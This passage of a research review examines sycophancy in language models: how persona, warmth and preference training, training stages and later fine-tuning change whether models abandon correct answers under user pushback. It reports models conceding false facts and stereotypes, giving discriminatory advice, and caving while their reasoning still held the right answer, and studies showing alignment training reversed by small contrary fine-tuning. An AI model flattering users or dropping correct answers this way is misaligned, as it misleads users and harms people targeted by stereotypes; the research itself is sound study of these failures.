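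Another test put a contrary response in the prompt. The original model, with no persona, answered first in the ordinary assistant style. The user then said "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue the conversation. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which would be 1 if it identified every persona correctly.

| Model | Preference training only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
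| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The gain could come from more data or from a different kind of data. The second stage added 12,000 transcripts, introduced new kinds of text, and replaced DPO with SFT at the same time. Maiya and colleagues say that varying the amount, diversity and source of the transcripts would help explain how they work. One useful control would be SFT on an equally large set of in-persona responses to ordinary prompts. If it produced the same gain, the self-descriptions and self-conversations would have no special value.

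The kind of data probably had some effect, since both the ten-turn conversations and the self-descriptions would increase coverage. The conversations gave the models practice at keeping a persona over several turns, which the test required. The self-descriptions added details that were not in the original statements. For example, a nonchalant Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

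Training examples of pressure are a less likely explanation, because both speakers in the self-conversations had the same persona and neither was set up to challenge it. If such examples weren't the cause, a model can learn to keep a persona despite contrary text without being trained on challenges. But "Tell me more" doesn't dispute anything, so this doesn't show that a model would keep its persona if a user repeatedly objected to it. A higher score could also partly reflect a higher baseline rate.

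### Training for warmth

Persona training can also weaken a model's resistance to false claims that the training never mentions. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between users and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 responses in a warmer tone without changing their meaning or facts. They then used SFT to train five models on the rewritten conversations and tested each model after two passes through the data.

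The test questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some versions the user added a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and saying it was probably London. On the plain questions, the warm models' error rates were about 7 percentage points higher than the original models'. When the user stated a false belief, the gap grew to 11 points. So only about 4 of those 11 points come from extra yielding, and the rest come from a general loss of accuracy. When the user also expressed an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points.

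Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct tone. Those models' error rates ended up between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than before. Since the number of conversations and their topics were the same, neither fine-tuning itself nor the amount of it caused the warm models' loss of accuracy. The two styles may differ in more than warmth, though. The warm responses used more validating language, so they may have given the models some practice at agreeing with users.

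Warmth training did not make the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. This may be because the researchers sampled the training conversations equally from six categories, one of which was refusals. The models were therefore still trained to refuse, in a warm tone, but few of the conversations may have shown an assistant correcting a mistaken user. This explanation is speculative, and in the test of harmful requests, no user argued against a refusal.

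Sadab and colleagues' persuasion dialogues had empathetic openings, so warmth might also explain part of the increase in what Qwen3 8B gave away. In both experiments, training on a style or a role changed how models responded to pressure on matters the training didn't cover. In the Bayesian account, this could be a change in slope, so that each objection moves the model further whatever the topic. The extra errors on plain questions suggest that warmth training lowered some starting probabilities too.

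This complicates measuring the effect of training frequency. Suppose a researcher trains one model on 100 examples of a fact and another on 10,000, all in a friendly tone. The second model would get more practice at stating the fact but also more training in warmth, and the two could have opposite effects on its resistance to pushback. The researcher would need to add other friendly examples to the smaller dataset so that both models were trained equally in warmth.

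### Resistance or stubbornness

A model that gives in less often may have learned to ignore objections, including good ones. In *SycoBench-600*, Sinha (2026) therefore tested whether seven assistants could accept correct suggestions while resisting wrong ones, and found large differences between the assistants. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found that the two abilities can trade off against each other.

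Shapira and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions along with a suggested answer, which came either from the user or from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. On half of the questions, the model had been wrong on its own and the suggestion was right. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of the trustworthy source's, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus was therefore much more resistant than Sonnet to users, but also to sources described as trustworthy.

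These two models could differ because one was more confident in its first answer. To control for this, Shapira and colleagues changed the behavior of one model at a time, using system prompts against sycophancy and, in open models, activation steering. The prompts mentioned only users, but they also made models less likely to follow trustworthy sources. The drop in sycophancy correlated closely with the drop in following trustworthy sources, at 0.87 for frontier models and 0.90 for open ones. Disabling a small set of weights that supported sycophancy also made the models respond less to corrections from reliable sources, while leaving their other abilities largely intact.

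Ma and colleagues found a similar drawback when they trained models to resist pushback. They built preference pairs that favored keeping a correct answer when a user disputed it without evidence, and trained four models on them with DPO. On fact-checking questions, the share of correct answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave up fell by 32.9 percentage points. But the model also corrected its mistakes 53.7 percentage points less often after reading a reference note that supported the right answer.

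On questions about obscure people and places, however, the same training lowered yielding by 41.9 points and made corrections 9.6 points more common. Overall, the training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In 9 of those 12, at least one of two measures of correction got worse, though some of the declines were small.

The models may have corrected fewer mistakes partly because every objection in this training was unsupported. A model could do well by repeating its first answer whenever the user disagreed, without learning to tell a good objection from a bad one. Ma and colleagues also trained models on a combined set that included pairs in which the model corrected a mistake after seeing evidence. With this set, the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B gave up right answers on the fact-checking questions fell by 26.4 points, and its correction rate rose by 0.9 points.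 Its correction rate had fallen by 53.7 points when all the objections in training were unsupported. In 7 of the 16 combinations, however, some measures improved while others got worse.

This side effect could also arise because yielding and correction depend on some of the same parts of the model. Ma and colleagues identified the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behavior. The two sets shared between 38% and 90% of their neurons, depending on the model and dataset, whereas two random sets would share almost none. Training that weakens one behavior may therefore weaken the other unless the examples teach the model to separate them.

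The models had different numbers of pairs, so their data also include an informal test of whether more pressure examples produce more resistance. The table gives the average change in how often each model gave up a right answer, across the four datasets. The last column is for SFT on the preferred response from each pair.

| Model | Pressure pairs | Yielding before training | Change after DPO | Change after SFT |
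|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 336 | 70.5% | −31.8 points | −17.3 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 399 | 49.9% | −17.0 points | −17.3 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,006 | 17.1% | +11.1 points | −0.3 points |

Qwen had the most pressure pairs, but DPO made it yield more often on all four datasets. Qwen also differed from the other models in ways besides its number of pairs, so this result doesn't show that extra pairs are harmful. It seldom gave in before training, so it had less room to improve, and many of its pairs may have rewarded something it already did. The same examples also had different effects under DPO than under SFT. As in Huang and colleagues' study, the number of pressure examples predicted resistance poorly across models.

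Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had more success with a mixed approach. They generated branching dialogues in which two models debated trivia questions, and scored each reply by whether it was correct and how many correct answers followed from it. Some of the resulting preference pairs favored resisting the other speaker and some favored accepting a correction. Pairs that favored resisting were more common, so the researchers discarded some to balance the two kinds.

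In a test where another model argued for a false answer, the original Llama 3.1 70B adopted that answer 60.8% of the time. Training only to resist lowered this to 15.1%, and training only to accept raised it to 85.8%. Balanced training, which taught the model to do both, lowered it to 22.7%, most of the reduction that resist-only training produced. Balanced training also avoided the loss of accuracy on plain questions. The model got 73.2% right before a user asked whether it was sure and 73.4% afterward. On conversations that mixed good and bad arguments, balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9% to 63.9%.

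If the resist-only model trained on all the resistance pairs, the balanced model reached a similar level with fewer of them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency, because balanced training also added examples of accepting a correction. The rate of adopting false answers also varied more across three runs with resist-only training, with a standard deviation of 13.6 points compared with 4.0 for balanced training.

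After balanced training, models changed their answer mainly when they assigned it a low probability and the alternative a high one. Training frequency could therefore affect whether a model holds to an answer by changing its initial confidence in that answer. A model that had learned to reject every objection would instead hold to common and rare facts equally.

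## Released models and training checkpoints under pushback

Some researchers test models that developers have already released, along with checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at different points in training. This lets them study many more models and much longer disputes than if they trained the models themselves. They don't control what the models trained on, however, so their results can show which dispositions withstand pushback and when resistance appears, but are only weak evidence of the cause.

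### Collapse over 25 turns

The longest of these disputes are in SPINE, from September 2026. Tang and colleagues tested seven models on two sets of 100 questions. The first set contains questions based on a false fact, and the second contains requests for advice based on a stereotype, such as that people from a certain country are thieves. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who never concedes. For each message, it chose either plain disagreement or one of 23 fallacies, such as an appeal to pity or tradition. Claude also judged the replies, and its verdicts matched a human annotator's in 88 of 100 cases.

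The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model had collapsed by turn 5 and by turn 25.

| Model | False facts, turn 5 | False facts, turn 25 | Stereotypes, turn 5 | Stereotypes, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 57 | 90 | 17 | 44 |
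| Olmo 3 7B Think | 57 | 88 | 25 | 62 |

All six models collapsed more often on false facts than on stereotypes. Short tests missed many failures and sometimes ranked the models misleadingly. At turn 5, Olmo 3 Think looked firmer than Gemini on stereotypes, but by turn 25 each had collapsed on 62% of them. Claude's scores are less certain because Claude was also the judge. The Olmo models could see only the ten most recent turns, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with the others. The table omits the seventh model, the base version of Olmo, because its repeated replies make its scores unusable.

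A collapse rate also depends on how well the simulated user argues. Tang and colleagues varied this user in disputes with DeepSeek about false facts. With four pre-written follow-ups, DeepSeek collapsed on 20% of questions by turn 5, compared with 50% in the full test. The rate at turn 25 fell from 92% to 75% when a weaker model played the user, and to 81% when the user had only four tactics. Changing how randomly DeepSeek chose its words made almost no difference. A fair comparison of two dispositions therefore needs simulated users who argue equally well.

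### Does training coverage explain the gap?

Tang and colleagues attribute the gap between the two sets to harmlessness training, which covers stereotypes but not ordinary facts. If they are right, the gap is evidence from released models that more heavily trained behaviors hold up better. But the two sets also differ in how well the models had learned the correct position, in what counts as a collapse, and in the stakes.

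The gap isn't simply due to models not knowing the correct answer at the start. Every model in the table initially stated the correct position in every stereotype dispute, but failed to do so on 2 to 37 of the false facts. Excluding those failures, the models still collapsed on 64% to 97% of the remaining false facts by turn 25, compared with 20% to 62% of the stereotypes. However, a model can state two positions correctly and be much less sure of one of them. If the models were less sure how stoplights detect cars than that a stereotype is false, the Bayesian account would predict a gap even without training in resisting pushback.

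The definition of collapse matters more. A model counts as collapsing only if it asserts the false claim as a general truth, and it can give a prejudiced user most of what they want without asserting that. In one reply that counted as holding firm, a model advised the user to act as if everyone in a country were out to get them. Gemini gave discriminatory advice in 41 of its 100 stereotype disputes, including 16 of the 38 in which it never collapsed. Counting those 16 as collapses would raise its rate from 62% to 78%. The same change would raise the other models' rates by 2 to 6 points.

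Tang and colleagues also recorded "soft caves", replies that drop the correct position and mostly validate the user, or at least stop arguing, without asserting the false claim. The next table uses a looser measure that includes them, the percentage of disputes in which a model either collapsed or had at least one soft cave within 25 turns.

| Model | False facts | Stereotypes | Gap | Gap counting collapses only |
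|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 86 | 33 | 53 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95 | 68 | 27 | 53 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 91 | 9 | 37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 96 | 4 | 35 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 98 | 96 | 2 | 46 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 90 | 77 | 13 | 26 |

By this measure the gap nearly disappears for Gemini and Olmo 3 Instruct, shrinks for three others, and grows for GPT-5.6 Terra. The gaps shrink partly because rates near 100% have little room to differ. Still, most of these models seem to have learned to avoid endorsing a stereotype outright more than to keep objecting to it. That would fit training that penalizes the endorsement itself.

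An earlier benchmark found the opposite order. Hong and colleagues (2025) took their questions from the same two collections and counted a model as failing at its first reply that didn't challenge the false premise. Of their 17 models, 16 failed sooner on stereotypes than on false facts. GPT-4o lasted an average of 1.23 turns on stereotypes and 2.92 on false facts. Many failures came in the first reply. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct averaged 0.72 turns on stereotypes, so at least 28% of its first replies must have failed, probably by giving the advice without mentioning the stereotype. The scoring may not be the only reason for the reversal, because these models were older and the follow-ups were pre-written.

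The two sets also differ in what the model would be agreeing to. In SPINE, plain disagreement weakened the model's position in 24.5% of turns about false facts and 20.3% of turns about stereotypes, while emotional appeals did so in 58.7% and 37.3%. The most effective of these was an appeal to pity, in which the user says that the correction makes them feel stupid. It weakened the model's position in 80.3% of turns about false facts. Agreeing with a false claim about stoplights to comfort someone does little harm, whereas endorsing a stereotype harms other people, so models may respond to the two cases differently. This comparison is only suggestive, because the simulated user chose each tactic in response to how the dispute was going.

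The coverage explanation remains plausible, but these results don't test it, because nobody counted the training examples of either disposition for any of these models. Outsiders can't count them for the commercial models because the data aren't public. Olmo's data are public, but a test would need to compare the number of safety prompts with the number of examples in which an assistant defends a fact, and nobody has published the second number.

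### The correct position was often still in the reasoning

Researchers can read the reasoning of four of the models. Tang and colleagues had another model, Claude Fable 5, check whether this reasoning still contained the correct position when the four models collapsed.

| Model | False facts | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 65% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83% | 84% |
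| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 65% |

In one dispute about a stereotype, Gemini gave in at turn 22. Its reasoning included a dismissal of its own correction as "academic baggage" and a plan to validate the user's instinct. The 65% figure for Olmo on false facts is probably too low as a measure of knowing concessions, because in 37 of the 88 collapses behind it, the model hadn't first stated the correct position.

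If a model gives in while still reasoning about the right answer, training it on more statements of that answer may not help much. However, the model's earlier replies, which contained the correct position, were still in its prompt. The model could have taken the position in its reasoning from those replies, even if its own belief had changed.

Hong and colleagues tried to separate ignorance from sycophancy more directly. When a model failed to point out a false presupposition at the start, they asked it in a separate conversation whether the presupposition was true or false. Models correctly called it false in 51% to 75% of cases. A model that guessed would be right about half the time, so the lower end of this range is little evidence that the model knew the fact.

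### Base models and their trained versions

In the 2025 results of Hong and colleagues, base models, which have had only pretraining, usually resisted stereotypes more than their instruction-trained versions did. If training against harmful answers makes models resist stereotypes, the base models should have resisted them less. The table gives the average number of turns each model lasted on each set.

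| Model | Stereotypes, base | Stereotypes, instruct | False facts, base | False facts, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.33 | 0.72 | 1.65 | 1.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.41 | 1.14 | 2.12 | 2.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.77 | 1.32 | 2.15 | 2.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.53 | 0.85 | 1.59 | 1.45 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.17 | 2.36 | 1.51 | 1.86 |

Only Gemma became firmer on stereotypes after instruction training. On false facts, the changes were mostly small and went in both directions. In debates where the prompt assigned the model a stance, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B kept it after one objection 93.9% of the time, while the instruct version kept it 45.0% of the time. Larger models either showed no such difference or kept their stance more often after instruction training. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen, for example, went from 89.1% to 100%.

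Base models are hard to compare with assistants. They don't normally hold conversations, so Hong and colleagues put sample dialogues in the prompt to show them how. Half of the sample replies were sycophantic, so the prompt may have affected how much the models resisted. Base models also tend to repeat themselves, which can look like resistance to pushback.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, avoided some of these problems by using multiple-choice questions and reading the model's probabilities directly. They tested 13 checkpoints with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including base models and versions from later stages of training. For each question they measured the model's lead, meaning the log-odds of its own answer over a particular wrong answer. They then added a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" and measured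 the lead again:

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after the suggestion

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.90 and the suggested answer, option B, a probability of 0.02, so its lead is log(0.90/0.02), or about 3.8. If the suggestion changes the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.30, the lead falls to 0.7. The model keeps its answer because the push of 3.1 was smaller than its original lead. A second model that started with a lead of 2.0 would have switched after the same push. The original lead corresponds to the starting point in the Bayesian account, and the push corresponds to the weight of one objection.

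The two kinds of yielding had different origins. Every base model was already swayed by claims in its prompt, and more by a professor's claim than by an unreliable person's. Later training changed the size of these effects and made the models firmer against such claims, but the order of the sources stayed the same. When the model had already answered and the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. Every checkpoint with further training abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did, even when the answers compared were held equally firmly.

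Yao and colleagues also found that when the user's objection named a different answer, most of the models with further training gave up their most confident answers about as often as their least confident ones. If frequent training protects a fact by raising the model's confidence in it, this kind of objection would remove most of that protection. The result also doesn't fit a simple Bayesian account, in which an objection reduces every answer's lead over the alternatives by the same amount, so the answers with the largest leads survive. Yao and colleagues interpret the result as compliance with the user rather than a response to evidence.

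This conflicts with Jeripity Venkata's finding that four of five chat models, when challenged after answering, held to popular facts more often than to less popular ones. Most of the models in that study were much larger, and it used a subject's page views instead of the model's confidence. The user there also said that a new source disagreed, while the objections here came from the user alone. We can't tell which of these differences matters. But confidence may protect some models more than others, and it may protect smaller assistants very little.

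### Planting the first answer

Researchers disagree about when sycophancy appears. Yao and colleagues list earlier studies that trace it variously to pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, October 2026) reports the broadest test so far, on 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. A lineage is the series of checkpoints from early pretraining to one released model.

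Checkpoints give different first answers, which makes it hard to compare how their answers change later. Huang and Cai therefore wrote the first answer themselves. In one test item, the narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend because the friend is deathly allergic to nuts. The user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable, and the prompt shows the assistant giving a one-word verdict. The researchers ran each of 240 such accounts twice, once with each verdict. The user then stated the opposite opinion, asked something like "Are you sure?", or made a neutral remark about having looked at the question again. The researchers measured the probability of each verdict in the model's next answer.

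They defined capitulation as the extra chance that the model reverses the planted verdict because of the pressure:

capitulation = P(reversal after an opposing opinion) − P(reversal after a neutral remark)

They averaged this over the two planted verdicts and all the accounts. The subtraction is necessary because models often reverse a planted verdict without any pressure. At the end of its first pretraining stage, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 did so 46% of the time after the neutral remark. The measure counts any reversal caused by pressure, whether the planted verdict was right or wrong, so it shows how easily pressure changes a model's verdict, not how often the model ends up wrong.

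Olmo's capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of the start of mid-training, a late part of pretraining when its developers added data containing instructions. The reported reversal rates imply that the chance of reversal after an opposing opinion rose from about 0.70 to 0.91, while the chance after a neutral remark fell from 0.46 to about 0.32. So around two-fifths of the increase in capitulation came from the model keeping the planted verdict more often when nobody objected. The model seems to have learned from the new data both to stay consistent with its earlier reply and to follow a user who disagrees with it.

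The instruction data are an obvious possible cause, but other parts of the data changed at the same time, and Huang and Cai didn't isolate the cause. Other lineages showed different patterns. K2-Horizon already capitulated at the first checkpoint they could measure. In Apertus, an open model whose pretraining text also included instruction-style sources, capitulation stayed low until supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Across 29 lineages, capitulation typically changed by 0.11 from base model to released model, rising in some and falling in others.

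Yao and colleagues, by contrast, found little capitulation in base models, but they applied a different kind of pressure, an objection that named no alternative. At the checkpoint where Olmo's capitulation to an opposing opinion reached 0.59, its capitulation to bare challenges such as "Are you sure?" was −0.03, meaning slightly less reversal than after a neutral remark.

On factual claims, the two studies agree about at least one family. With a plain transcript format, Huang and Cai measured capitulation of 0.06 in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, 0.22 in Meta's Instruct version, and 0.12 in Tülu 3 8B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from the same base. At 70 billion parameters, however, both trained versions capitulated less than their base model (0.09 and 0.13, compared with 0.20), so further training doesn't always make a model capitulate more.

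### How much a model yields, and on which questions

Two models can yield equally often but on different questions, so Huang and Cai studied each model's pattern across questions separately from its average rate of yielding. In the peanut cookies case, an opposing opinion raised the chance of reversal from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes 3, which was trained from Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's Instruct version of the same base model.

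To find out where these patterns come from, they tried to predict which questions a released model would yield on. They first predicted this from how an earlier or related checkpoint answered without pressure. Then they added that checkpoint's responses to pressure and measured how much of the remaining error disappeared. If the checkpoint yielded on the same questions for the same reasons, nearly all of that error would disappear. The table gives the results for Tülu 3 8B.

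| Checkpoint used for the prediction | Remaining error removed |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 3% |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 44% |
| Tülu 3 8B after preference training | 85% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 19% |

Meta's model and Tülu share a base model, so each fact appeared equally often in their pretraining. If pretraining frequency alone determined which answers a model abandons under pressure, the two should have abandoned their answers on much the same questions. The same comparison on factual claims, using all 13 kinds of pressure, gave a larger difference. Tülu's own preference-stage checkpoint removed 76% of the error, while the best related model removed 2%.

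Pretraining frequency could still matter by making an answer more probable before any pushback. This comparison leaves out that effect because the first step of the prediction already accounts for how the model answers without pressure. Across the released models, those unpressured answers typically explained 71% of the variation in how far an opposing opinion moved moral verdicts and 45% for factual claims. The results suggest that the rest of the pattern, including how much weight an objection carries on each question, comes mostly from later training.

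Not every kind of later training rewrites the pattern. Huang and Cai also tested five versions of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT. For these, the base model removed between 33% and 94% of the error. This may be because reinforcement learning mostly strengthens answers a model already sometimes gives, whereas SFT and preference training introduce responses written by other models.

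How often a model reversed its verdict without pressure was a poor guide to where pressure would have the largest effect. Huang and Cai listed the fifth of questions on which Tülu 3 reversed its verdict most often without pressure. None were in the fifth that pressure affected most, although a random list would have matched 20% of them. This is partly because pressure can add few reversals where the model already reverses often. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu, a list from its own preference-stage checkpoint identified the most affected questions with 90% accuracy, and one from a related model did so with 50% accuracy. An experiment on training frequency therefore shouldn't assume that pressure changes the least stable answers most.

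### Counting the data in each training stage

Researchers often blame preference training for sycophancy, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In November 2026, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues) tested this explanation on three models with public checkpoints (Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B). One benchmark measures how often a model agrees with opinions in a user's self-description, another measures flattery and validation in personal advice, and a third, SycEval, measures how often a model drops a correct answer when someone proposes a wrong one.

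In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the SFT checkpoint's sycophancy score was at least 92% as high as the preference-trained checkpoint's. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the measured sycophancy was therefore present before preference training.

The 92% figure slightly understates the importance of the later stages, because a model that ignored the user's views would still score about 50% on the opinion benchmark. Tülu scored 84.8% after SFT and 92.0% after preference training. Measured from 50%, the SFT checkpoint had 83% of the later checkpoint's sycophancy, rather than 92%. Olmo's largest increase on this benchmark, 11.7 points, came even later, in a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check.

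Only SycEval includes pushback, and its results are different from the others.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

The base models gave up correct answers most often. SycEval always names a wrong answer, and in half of its trials that answer comes before the question. Those trials test deference to a claim in the prompt, which Yao and colleagues found in every base model, so the result does not necessarily contradict the finding that base models resist objections. Base models also produced more malformed responses, so their scores are less reliable.

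Yang and colleagues then looked for sycophancy in the training data. They compared the model's internal activations on sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers to the same question, and called the average difference a "sycophancy direction". Pushing the activations along this direction made SmolLM3 and Tülu clearly more sycophantic, but had little effect on Olmo. They then measured how strongly samples from each training dataset activated the direction.

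| Model | Average score, SFT data | Average score, preference data | SFT examples per preference example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.025 | 0.025 | 43 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.052 | 0.066 | 17 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.001 | 7 |

SFT and preference data had equal average scores for SmolLM3, while preference data scored higher for Olmo and SFT data scored higher for Tülu. Because SFT used many more examples, Yang and colleagues concluded that SFT exposed the models to more sycophancy overall. Their analysis is one of the few attempts to relate the amount of training data to yielding in real models, and it fits the idea that a tendency grows with the number of examples that display it.

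This doesn't show that the volume caused the sycophancy, however, because nobody trained a model on less SFT data to see whether it became less sycophantic. Yang and colleagues also say that the scores don't establish causes. The scores measure how a finished model reacts to a text, not how training on that text would change it. They also depend on an arbitrary zero point, the average of all the training data sampled, so multiplying them by the number of examples doesn't give a meaningful total. The highest-scoring datasets contained many invented personas and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly measure a warm tone. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a warm tone can itself make models more sycophantic, but it isn't the same as giving in to an objection.

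An SFT example and a preference pair also have different effects on a model. Preference training acts on the difference between two responses, so a small set of pairs could have a large effect if the preferred response was consistently the more agreeable one. The preferred responses did score higher than the rejected ones in all three models. Preference-trained models wrote much of the SFT data, so that data may pass on the effects of their preference training.

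The number of training examples doesn't predict whether scores under pushback rise or fall. SFT used far more examples than preference training, yet all three models scored lower on SycEval after SFT than their base models did. SmolLM3 is a partial exception, because its score fell to 24.5% at a checkpoint between the base model and SFT, and SFT then raised it to 53.4%. The same stage of training can apparently make a model more or less willing to give up a correct answer, depending on what it had learned before.

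## What survives later fine-tuning

Later training can change how readily a model yields to pushback, and it can also weaken the disposition itself. If training a behavior more often protects it, the behavior should last longer when developers fine-tune the model on something else. Studies disagree on whether it does, partly because some measure how the model behaves and others measure what it can still recall.

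### How new training overwrites old behavior

Training changes a network's weights in small steps. The loss measures how badly the model predicted an example, and the gradient shows how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased. Each step moves the weights against the gradient of the new example. For a small step, the effect on an old example is

change in old loss ≈ −η × (g_old · g_new)

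where η is the step size and the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. Suppose a network has two weights, the old example's gradient is (2, 1), the new one's is (−1, 0.5), and η is 0.1. The sum is −1.5, so the step lowers the new loss by about 0.125 but raises the old loss by 0.15. If the training data included both examples, a later step on the old one would repair the damage. When the data contains only new material, nothing corrects the loss, and the result is catastrophic forgetting.

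The formula has no term for how often the model trained on the old example. That frequency can matter only through its effect on the weights, for example if more training gave the old answer a larger margin over the alternatives.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989 as catastrophic interference, and Roger Ratcliff studied it in models of recognition memory a year later. Researchers already had signs that the loss was often incomplete. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that early networks relearned lost material faster than they had first learned it, and that training on unrelated associations could restore some of it.

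### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, proposed that the size of each training dataset determines what survives. They treated a language model as a compressor, because a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. The compression rate γ is the encoded length divided by the original length. To compare datasets, they defined a normalized compression rate:

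normalized rate = log M − γ

Here M is the number of distinct responses in the dataset, after cutting them all to a fixed length.

Ji and colleagues' theorem concerns a model trained on a large dataset D₁ (pretraining), a small dataset D₂ (alignment training), and a still smaller disturbance D₃. As D₃ grows, the normalized rate for D₂ changes about k times as fast as the rate for D₁, where k is the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂. They call this effect elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

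In a hypothetical case, D₁ has 1,000,000 examples and D₃ has 100. For large k, the proof shows that the change for D₂ is proportional to l/k and the change for D₁ is proportional to l/k², where l is the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂. The table gives these changes in millionths, with the unknown constants set to 1.

| Size of D₂ | k | l | Change for D₁ | Change for D₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
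| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| 20,000 | 50 | 0.005 | 2 | 100 |

Doubling the alignment data doesn't reduce the change for that data, because the size of D₂ cancels out of l/k, leaving the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₁. The theorem therefore predicts that a model's alignment training will give way before its pretraining, but not that a model with more alignment training will keep more of it.

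The theorem's assumptions limit what it can show about fine-tuning. The theorem describes one model trained on all three datasets together, so the old data is always there to correct the loss. In actual fine-tuning, the new data comes last and usually alone. The proof also assumes that the datasets are independent and that their response probabilities follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution. Ji and colleagues name the choice of distribution as the main limitation of their theory. The independence assumption may be a larger problem, because data that trains the opposite behavior is directly related to the alignment data it undoes.

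The sign is also inconsistent. In the printed formula, better compression gives a higher normalized rate, but Ji and colleagues treat a higher rate as worse. Their proof uses the printed formula, so it doesn't establish that the fit to the alignment data gets worse. The evidence for that has to come from their experiments.

### The rebound experiments

Ji and colleagues tested whether training is easier to undo than to continue. They fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved each model after each third of the data. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the responses of later ones, and vice versa. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on a general instruction dataset, for example, the loss was 0.167 from the last checkpoint to the first and 0.235 in the other direction. Some gaps were tiny,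 such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The lower loss could also mean that the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable text.

In the rebound experiments, researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples of a desired behavior, either continuing film reviews in a positive tone or answering safely. They then trained each model on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite behavior. Models trained on more examples of the desired behavior scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster under a small amount of opposite training and ended up lower. The decline then slowed.

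This directly challenges the idea that more training gives more resistance, because the extra examples made the behavior more common at baseline but also easier to reverse. The effect also appeared when the researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO) for the contrary training, and when they trained the undesired behavior first and the desired one second. Among Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the effect was stronger in the larger models. A 72-billion-parameter model also showed it.

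Ji and colleagues explain the rebound as a return toward pretraining. Their evidence is that the initial decline was faster in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining, in comparisons covering 0.1 to 3 trillion tokens. If they are right, heavy training protects the behavior the model learned in pretraining. But the contrary data trained the opposite behavior directly, so a falling score doesn't show that the model was returning to its pretrained state. The decline could also have slowed later because the share of positive reviews can't fall below zero.

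### Narrow training may be easier to reverse

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different explanation, in which the variety of the model's responses matters. They derived a formula for how supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the probability s that a model behaves as intended. In its simplest form, for a single word of the response,

change in s ∝ s(1 − s) × (rebound + drive)

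rebound = −s × c⁺ + (1 − s) × c⁻

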